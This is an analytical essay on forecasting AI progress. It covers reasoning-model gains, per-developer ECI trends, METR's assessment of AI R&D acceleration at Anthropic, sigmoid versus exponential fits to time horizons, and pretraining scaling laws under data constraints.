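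Both models in a pair share the same pretraining, so better pretraining can't explain the difference between them. But that difference still combines the effects of reinforcement learning and inference compute, and developers may also have used different data in the rest of the later training. For example, DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 is not a reasoning model, and Epoch AI lists it with the same training compute as the original, but it scored 137.08. R1's advantage is 6.6 points over the original V3 and 2.6 over the March version, so the measured effect of reasoning depends on how much effort the developer put into the non-reasoning model.

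The size of the gain also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on mock math competition papers as on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI expects that some tasks gained almost nothing. METR's results for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also suggest that the gain varies by test. R1's time horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a factor of 1.5. A gain of 6.6 ECI points would normally correspond to a factor of about 2.5, though the uncertainty in both horizons is wide enough to include that.

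A single pair measures a difference in level at one moment, but a sequence of pairs could show whether a technique's contribution is growing, which is more useful to a forecaster. From DeepSeek's pair to Qwen's, about half a year later, the score without long reasoning rose by 5.9 points and the score with it rose by 5.1, both about 10 points a year. At the slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, the gap would have widened by about 4 points, but it narrowed by 0.8.

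Perhaps reasoning gave these open-weight models a one-time gain, and most of the later progress came from improvements that both kinds of model shared, such as better pretraining. Developers may also have trained their ordinary models partly on the output of reasoning models, in which case the ordinary models' scores include some of the reasoning technique's benefit. Two pairs from two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and errors of a point or two in the scores could account for the narrowing. But a regular supply of such pairs would be a better monitor than the two record lines, because both sides of the comparison would keep getting new models.

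### Splitting the trend by developer

The trend in the overall record can also change because a single company overtakes the rest. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread the blogger was still adding to in late 2026, argues that this happened twice. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and soon held the record, so the record's trend became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

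Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check, again using only the first and last model of each period.

| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13.5 |
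| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

The dates fit the argument well. OpenAI's pace changed in autumn 2024. Anthropic's hardly changed then, but did about a year later. The record across all companies did not speed up a second time. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

nostalgebraist then asks why anyone should look for a new cause of Anthropic's speed-up. It could be the same one that OpenAI had already had, from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later. For the detection of a plateau this matters a great deal. If each company gets one such boost, the overall record could slow down once the last of the leaders has had it, even though every company's chart had recently shown an acceleration.

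The sizes of the two changes fit the argument less well than their dates do. On these figures, OpenAI's pace far more than doubled, from a very low start. Anthropic was already gaining 12 to 13 points a year before its break, close to the pace that reasoning models brought to the record as a whole. It had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The argument could still hold if Anthropic first trained models to reason on a small scale and scaled up only later. Figures for Anthropic's reinforcement learning compute would show whether it did, but the company hasn't published them.

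### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has seen such figures. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

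The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Another possible reason, based on nostalgebraist's account, is that other companies sped up earlier, which dilutes Anthropic's speed-up in the combined trend.

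METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. This conflicts with the idea that the late arrival of reasoning is the main cause today. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement because the supporting evidence is among the material Anthropic removed.

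*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what METR's conclusion would imply. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods, so doubling progress through methods alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

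Data from OpenAI provide a partial cross-check. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI coding tools about tenfold between July and November 2026 and changed many more lines of code, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If experiments are the bottleneck, more code won't produce a matching gain in progress. The comparison assumes that the two companies work in similar ways. It also doesn't account for the quality of experiments, and one well-chosen experiment can be as useful as several poor ones.

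Whichever cause is right, a company-wide speed-up is weak evidence about the returns to any one technique. For example, if AI doubles the research effort behind pretraining, the loss could keep falling at its old rate even though each unit of effort now reduces it less. METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its public findings include no acceleration figure for either.

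### How many releases reveal a break

The dispute about Anthropic is partly about whether its rate of improvement changed at all. A company that improves steadily could release one unusually good model, perhaps because it is unusually large, and then return to its old pace. With only a few models after that release, a steeper line would fit the scores almost as well as a single jump.

Claude Mythos, a family of larger models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, may have been such a jump. Anthropic's line through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the extended line, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress.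 Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out, because they also score high and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Trends in the public ECI scores are just as sensitive to a single model. The table above shows Anthropic gaining 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times its earlier pace, over a period that ends with Claude Fable 5. If the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier pace. If it ends with Claude Opus 5, released six weeks after Fable 5, the rate is 18.0 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier pace.

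dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. A line through the recent Opus models alone rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line, which can't last because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has doubled only recently, but the comment also allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

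A simple calculation shows how many releases a forecaster should wait for. Assume that the old line is known exactly and that the pace then changes by Δ points a year. New records arrive t₁, t₂ and so on years after the change, and their scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s. The strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is on average

z = Δ √(t₁² + t₂² + …) / s

Because of the squares, late releases count for much more than early ones. Right after a change, the old and new lines are so close together that even a precise score isn't enough to tell them apart. With a z of 2.8, the usual test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the change.

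The 13 record-setting reasoning models deviate from Epoch AI's trend line by about 1.2 points, and a new one arrived every 53 days on average. If the pace of 14 points a year fell because one technique stopped contributing, the waiting times would be as follows.

| Share of the pace that the technique had supplied | Drop in points a year | New records needed | Time since the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
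| Half | 7.0 | 3 | 5 months |
| A fifth | 2.8 | 6 | 10 months |
| A tenth | 1.4 | 9 | 16 months |

Real waiting times are longer because the old trend line is an estimate, nobody knows the date of the stall in advance, and records arrive less often when progress slows. The calculation also assumes that no other technique speeds up and offsets the stall.

Adding more models helps only if they add new information about the trend. METR's chart includes unreleased Anthropic models, but dprkay notes that two of them share dates with public models and are probably other versions trained from the same base. If a base model happens to score well on the benchmarks in the index, all of its versions will too, so three versions of one model provide much less evidence about the trend than three separate models.

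## Fitting S-curves, and what the shape of a curve cannot show

A technique that approaches a limit usually slows down gradually. Some forecasters therefore fit an S-curve, or sigmoid, instead of searching for a sudden break. If the fit is right, it gives both the date when growth started to fade and the level at which it will stop. The usual equation is the logistic curve again, this time as a function of the date:

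h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here h is capability, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the date of the inflection, when capability is rising fastest in absolute terms. At the inflection the exponent is zero and h is half of K, so doubling the capability at that date gives the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani applied this to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). METR's chart shows the horizons growing exponentially since 2019, but a single sigmoid fitted to the same horizons had its inflection point on June 6, 2025. The researchers also modeled capability as base ability multiplied by reasoning ability, with each following its own sigmoid. In this model, base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its own on June 6, 2026.

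### The ceiling implied by the single sigmoid

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the figures needed to work out the ceiling. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July, had one of 109. A sigmoid passing close to both would have stood at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes. These are the leading models that followed:

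| Model | Date | Horizon in minutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 68 to 281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 | 59 to 252 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 81 to 411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (newer tasks) | February 2026 | about 720 | 318 to 3,960 |

The ceiling looked plausible for a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model with an estimate above it, which METR published in December 2025, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani did not use that model. Including it would not have settled whether the ceiling was real, because the interval around its estimate extends well below 200 minutes.

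The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 did settle the question. METR measured this model on its newer tasks, which give somewhat different results, so the ceiling needs adjusting before the two can be compared. Among the recent models that METR measured on both sets of tasks, GPT-5's result changed the most, rising by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 310 minutes, and even the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is above that.

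Later models are even further above the implied ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, which is roughly 2,400 minutes, or 12 times the ceiling.

The paper's conclusion also allows for linear growth, but the data contradict that too. The best horizon rose by less than 4 minutes a month from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, then by about 140 minutes a month until November 2026.

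### Why the sigmoid fitted the data

The paper compares its curves with METR's by their mean squared error in predicting the time horizon. These errors are not comparable, as the paper acknowledges, because the fitting procedures had different targets.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure tries to match |
|---|---|
| METR's exponential | The logarithm of each horizon |
| Single sigmoid | Each horizon in minutes |
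| Base ability times reasoning ability | Task outcomes, through a probability model |

Judging all three models by squared error in minutes favours the single sigmoid, the only one fitted to minimise that error. The paper also calculates the errors on the data used for fitting, which favours its own models because they have more parameters than METR's line.

Squared error in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest models. METR originally estimated 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, so a curve that put GPT-4 at zero would add only 29 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that missed Grok 4's estimate by a tenth would add 119. The single sigmoid could therefore get the first years almost entirely wrong with little increase in its total error.

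On a logarithmic scale those years count fully, and the sigmoid has the wrong shape. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − h/K), which starts at r and can only fall. By the inflection the rate has halved, so capability should take twice as long to double as it did at the start. In METR's data, the doubling time has instead become shorter. On the original tasks, it was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the newer tasks, it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

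The date of an inflection also depends on the units. A curve that is a sigmoid in minutes has no inflection on a logarithmic scale, because there it bends downwards from the start. Neither scale is clearly the right one, since Nguyen and Fithian found that the logarithmic scale is uneven too. A ceiling is still a ceiling on either scale, so it is better to test for a ceiling than for an inflection.

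### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

The second model covers the case where one technique stalls while another keeps improving. It multiplies the techniques' effects, whereas the sum of two S-curves described at the start adds them. If base ability grows by 40% in a year and reasoning ability by 100%, capability grows by 180%, since 1.4 × 2 = 2.8. If base ability then levels off and reasoning ability keeps doubling every year, capability still doubles every year.

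Ge, Bastani and Bastani say that the multiplication needs much more testing. The matched pairs of models in the previous section offer it some rough support. In three of the four pairs, reasoning added a similar number of ECI points even though the base models differed in strength. A constant gain in points means a roughly constant factor in minutes, as the multiplication requires. But three pairs are very few, and METR's figures for one of them suggest a smaller factor.

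The paper also proves a theorem about products of sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced. In its simplest form there are two:

f(x) = σ(x − s) × σ(x − 2s)

Here σ is the logistic curve from earlier, x is time in suitable units, and s is the gap between the inflections. Each factor grows exponentially well before its inflection and is almost exactly 1 well after it. If s is large enough, the product goes through three stages.

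| Stage | Approximate value of f(x) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before both inflections | e^(2x − 3s) | 2 |
| Between the inflections | e^(x − 2s) | 1 |
| After both inflections | 1 | 0 |

With n factors, the product at first grows n times as fast as a single factor, and its growth rate drops by one factor's rate each time a factor saturates. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the product that capture this pattern. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

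The plateau in the forecast is therefore largely a result of the assumptions. The authors acknowledge that their model assumes progress levels off unless there is another major breakthrough. The overall trend cannot show how many factors there are. A growth rate of 2 could come from two techniques that each contribute 1, or from a single technique that contributes 2. If one technique saturates, the growth rate falls to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second.

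The theorem also makes the acceleration in METR's data hard to explain, because the growth rate of a product of pure sigmoids can fall but never rise. To reproduce the acceleration, a statistical model needs something extra, such as a reasoning factor that equals 1 for ordinary AI models and rises only once reasoning models arrive.

### Testing the two-part forecast

The two-part model should be tested separately because it allowed for much more progress than the single sigmoid. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. After that, METR's curve keeps getting steeper, while the two-part model approaches a plateau.

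If the product stands for the time horizon itself, its implied ceiling can be worked out in much the same way. On June 6, 2026, reasoning ability was at half its ceiling. Base ability had passed its inflection, so it was between half its ceiling and all of it. The product's ceiling is therefore between two and four times the horizon on that date.

According to Faisal, METR's November update found that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have doubled by late September 2026 and would quadruple by mid-January 2027. The horizon has probably passed the lower end of the range but has not reached the upper end. If the pace continues into spring 2027, this forecast will also have failed.

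An exact test is difficult because the starting level is so uncertain. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR changed those tasks again in November, so a threefold rise between June and November could be partly due to the change in tasks.

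Other evidence also suggests there is no plateau. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding covers only one company and rests partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.

### Did base models level off in late 2024?

In the model, the inflection in base ability comes ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Ge, Bastani and Bastani take this as support for their view that reasoning has driven most of the improvement since. But at the inflection, base ability would have been growing at its fastest in absolute terms, with half of its eventual level still to come. Its gains would have shrunk from then on, reaching a plateau only later.

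The later results already described don't show shrinking gains. GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2, both released after the supposed inflection, were above the trend for non-reasoning models, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Loss and time horizon are measured on different scales, so a falling loss can't strictly rule out a sigmoid in base ability. But if gains in base ability had been shrinking since late 2024, there would be no reason to expect the loss to fall faster.

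The date may reflect which models METR tested. After o1-preview, most of the leading models on its chart were reasoning models, so the data showed improvements in their base models only in combination with the effects of reasoning. The split between the two factors then depends heavily on the curve shapes the analyst assumed. In the example above, capability grew by 180% with base ability up 40% and reasoning ability up 100%, but it would have grown by the same amount with the two figures swapped. Measuring base models alone, or more pairs of models that share a base model, can separate these cases.

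### How late a ceiling becomes visible

The single sigmoid failed partly because it was fitted before the data could show a ceiling. The table below compares three hypothetical trends that all start at about 6 minutes and double every six months at first. One is exponential, and the other two are sigmoids with very different ceilings.

| Month | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 16,000 minutes | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,600 minutes |
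|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 (last measurement) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| 36 | 400 | 390 | 320 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,455 | 800 |
| 60 | 6,400 | 4,571 | 1,280 |

At the last measurement, the lower sigmoid is 6% below the exponential. METR's interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes, so a gap of 6 minutes would be too small to detect. Three years later, the exponential is five times as high as the lower sigmoid. When the lower sigmoid reaches its inflection in month 48, it is still half as high as the exponential, and a forecaster might easily attribute that gap to a disappointing release.

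The same problem makes the estimated ceiling unstable. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements can produce very different ceilings. In month 24, a difference of 5 minutes separates a ceiling of 1,600 minutes from one of 16,000. METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data.

A rough calculation shows how long a forecaster would have to wait to tell a sigmoid from an exponential. Suppose there is one record-setting model per doubling time, starting ten doubling times before the inflection, and that measurement errors are independent and within a factor of two 95% of the time. If the trend is a sigmoid, the evidence against the best-fitting exponential grows as follows, with time counted in doublings at the original pace.

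| Latest model | Share of the ceiling reached | Average strength of the evidence, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling time before the inflection | 33% | 0.6 |
| At the inflection | 50% | 1.1 |
| One doubling time after | 67% | 1.9 |
| Two doubling times after | 80% | 2.8 |

Capability is at four fifths of its ceiling by the time the evidence reaches 2.8 standard errors, the same threshold as for a sudden break. With a doubling time of four months, the forecaster would wait about eight months after the inflection. Estimating the height of the ceiling takes more data than detecting that it exists.

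More accurate measurements would make it possible to detect the slowdown sooner. If the errors were half as large, the evidence would already reach 2.3 standard errors at the inflection. A second technique would delay detection, because a rise in one technique can cancel the slowdown in the other.

### What survives of the criticism

METR favors the exponential mostly because it is simple. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, used data from only 11 frontier models. An exponential has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate, and it accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Straight lines and hyperbolas fitted poorly. More flexible curves might have followed the data more closely, but the researchers expected them to fit noise and predict less well. Because the early part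 of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential, they thought it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau would come.

That is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it can't show that no ceiling is near. Either sigmoid in the imaginary example would have passed the same test in month 24. METR's preference has held up because growth has continued, which nobody could have known from the 2025 chart.

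Exponential forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. By November, the best models had reached about 40 hours, or a working week. The long-run exponential was therefore too low by a factor of about two, and the single sigmoid's ceiling was too low by a factor of 12.

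Ge, Bastani and Bastani wanted only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they offered their models as a plausible alternative without claiming a rigorous forecast. Their argument for fragility holds even if the sigmoid is wrong. Any forecaster who extends METR's line is assuming that new techniques will keep arriving or that the current ones have plenty of room left to improve, and the fit to past data supports neither assumption.

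The abstract's stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, has not held up, because growth on METR's tasks over the following months was at least exponential. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML states the claim in its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The possibility that exponential forecasts fit benchmarks but not useful work has since received more attention. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on work that their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios were constant, horizons on real work would follow the same trend some years later. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal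 horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, and the internal tasks differ from METR's in many ways. If the difference in growth persists, the exponential could continue on METR's tasks and still forecast useful work poorly.

Critics of exponential forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts this as technically true but objects to its use as a forecast, since it gives no date for the slowdown. One of the essay's examples is an epidemic, which slows once most people have had the disease. A forecaster knows something about that ceiling without inferring it from the shape of the early curve, because an outbreak can't infect more people than the population contains. AI capability has no such known limit, so evidence about a ceiling has to come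 from the techniques themselves, including how much compute and data developers can still add and how much each addition improves capability.

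## Separating the returns to pretraining from what is put into it

For pretraining, researchers can measure directly how much each addition of compute helps. They train a series of models of increasing size by one method, record each model's compute and loss, and fit a scaling law. The simplest version is:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss on a fixed test text, and C is the compute used for pretraining. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because nobody could predict every next word. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is reducible. A is its size at one unit of compute, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks, since every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−α).

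### Testing a new run against the curve

Suppose a fit to a developer's earlier models gives an α of 0.05 and a floor of 0.40, and the largest of those models has a loss of 0.90. Its reducible loss is then 0.50. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.891, a reduction of about 11%. The reducible loss should therefore fall to about 0.446 and the total loss to about 0.846.

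Now suppose the new model's reducible loss is 0.49. The old curve reaches 0.49 with only (0.50/0.49)^(1/0.05), or 1.5, times the compute, but the developer used ten times as much. Either the curve has bent or something went wrong in the run. If the developer had used the same compute as before, the curve would have predicted 0.50 again, so a flat loss would not be evidence of either problem.

A bend is hard to tell from a failed run because some failures mainly affect large models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the practice of training large models, lists about ten ways in which scaling can fail. One is a bug that barely affects small models but ruins large ones, such as a programming error that may let a little information about later tokens leak into the prediction of earlier ones. A small model can't exploit the leak, but a large one learns to rely on it and then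 collapses. Badly chosen learning rates and numerical instability also tend to do more damage at larger scales.

The developer could train a few models of intermediate size, but a fault whose damage grows steadily with size would produce the same smooth bend as real saturation. Finding and fixing the fault and then repeating the run is more informative. A competitor's success at the same scale would also count against saturation.

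The forecaster also has to use the compute spent on training the model, not the total spent on developing it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that developing it probably took more compute in total, counting experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who put total compute into the formula would have expected a lower loss and might have mistaken a pause in the growth of training compute for saturation.

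Exponents don't transfer well between developers either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on their own small models. This is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another team had found with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A well-known study with a different tokenizer and different data had found 0.154. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss at an exponent of 0.093 and 30% at 0.154. A forecaster who applied the larger exponent to models that follow the smaller one could report a bend in a curve that was actually straight.

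### Why the floor is hard to estimate

Researchers infer the floor from how the curve flattens. Within the range of the models they have trained, a low floor with a small exponent looks almost the same as a high floor with a large exponent. The table below shows the curve from the example and two others fitted to the same four models. Compute is in multiples of the compute used for the largest model so far.

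| Compute | Floor 0, α = 0.030 | Floor 0.40, α = 0.050 | Floor 0.60, α = 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.105 | 1.106 | 1.109 |
| 0.01 | 1.031 | 1.029 | 1.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 10 (forecast) | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.779 |

For the four existing models, the three curves differ by at most 0.004. But a loss of 0.75 requires about 420 times the largest model's compute according to the first curve, 1,250 times according to the second and 10,000 times according to the third. A new model with a loss of 0.853 at ten times the compute would therefore not prove that the trend has bent, because it would miss one curve that fits the existing models well but fall on another. The total of 0.89 in the example is well above all three curves.

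Scaling laws fitted to real data are just as ambiguous. Researchers usually fit a scaling law by starting an optimiser from a grid of guesses and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as that result. When extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they required for the same loss. Poor optimisation explains some of this, since the usual procedure gave fitting errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. In a synthetic example, however, two curves within 1% of the smallest error still differed by a factor of 74.6.

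Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, discards every box that can't contain a good fit, and reports the full range of predictions from the rest. A new model that falls outside this range is much better evidence of a bend than one that deviates from a single fitted curve.

Published margins of error can be far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reported narrow confidence intervals for their influential Chinchilla scaling law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that intervals this narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The optimiser the team used to fit the law had also stopped before reaching the best fit.

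*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from a Chinchilla chart and repeated the fit. The interval for the exponent that determines how to divide extra compute between model size and data was about 0.045 wide, instead of the original 0.001. The new fit still supports the central estimate of 0.50, and therefore Chinchilla's main advice to increase both equally. More generally, *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) finds that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change a scaling study's conclusions.

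### When compute grows but data does not

The formula with a single C assumes that developers can increase everything a larger run needs. The Chinchilla law separates model size from data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the second term is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the third is the loss added because it has seen too little text. Compute is about 6ND operations. These exponents apply to parameters and tokens, so they differ from the α for compute.

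The earlier example fits this form if the two terms are 0.25 each and both exponents are 0.10. With ten times the compute, the developer makes the model and the dataset each √10 times as large, and the reducible loss falls from 0.50 to 0.446, as before. Now suppose there is no more text, so all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

| Compute | Reducible loss, data growing | Reducible loss, data fixed |
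|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.449 |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 1,000 | 0.354 | 0.375 |

After one tenfold increase in compute, the data shortage has almost no visible effect. After three, the 1,000-fold increase lowers the loss only as much as a roughly 310-fold increase would have with enough data, and the reducible loss can never fall below 0.25 without more data. The bend in the curve is real, but it reflects the returns to compute at a fixed amount of data, and new text would bring the curve back down.

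Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues modelled this in 2023 by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5 and 40 are worth 14.9, and more repetition can never raise the value above 16 passes of fresh text. This matches earlier experiments that *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes, in which repeating text for about four passes did almost no harm, gains continued to about 16 passes, and gains ended at 40.

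In that formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. But Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that too much repetition raises the loss, because the model starts to memorise its text, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. Their simplest correction adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law of P × R × N/U, where P is a constant. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a law with separate terms for model size and data has the wrong form when text is scarce.

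Using the wrong scaling law can make pretraining appear to plateau. Lovelace and colleagues fixed compute at 2 × 10^19 operations and data at 500 million unique tokens, then trained the model that each law predicted would be best. The Chinchilla law's choice was 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Their own law's choice was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was 0.14 lower. In the running example, a tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by only about 0.05. A developer who followed the Chinchilla law could therefore believe that pretraining had stopped working, when a different use of the same compute and text would have helped.

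### Dividing progress among compute, data and algorithms

The bend test also assumes that the training method stays the same, but over a year or two it changes. If better methods make each operation twice as useful, a run with ten times the compute is equivalent to one with twenty times the compute under the old methods, and the reducible loss in the example should fall to 0.430. A loss of 0.446, which looked like success, would then be too high. To run the test over longer periods, a forecaster needs to estimate how fast the methods improve.

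Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text collections and fitted a Chinchilla-style law with one addition. In their version, the effective number of parameters and tokens grows exponentially with the publication year, even if the actual numbers stay the same:

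N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. The data constrained the floor so poorly that most versions of the model left it out. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a factor of about 22,000 from better methods, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each source of improvement reduced the loss, averaging over the orders in which the sources could be added. Compute, including larger models and datasets, accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for the rest.

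The factor of 22,000 is a residual, the part that compute and the amount of data don't explain. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth that extra labour and capital can't account for. Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better-quality text. They also never observed a gain that large directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a model at the scale of 2023.

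### Algorithms that help only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to break the residual down into individual innovations. They removed these from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total factor at small scales stayed below 100.

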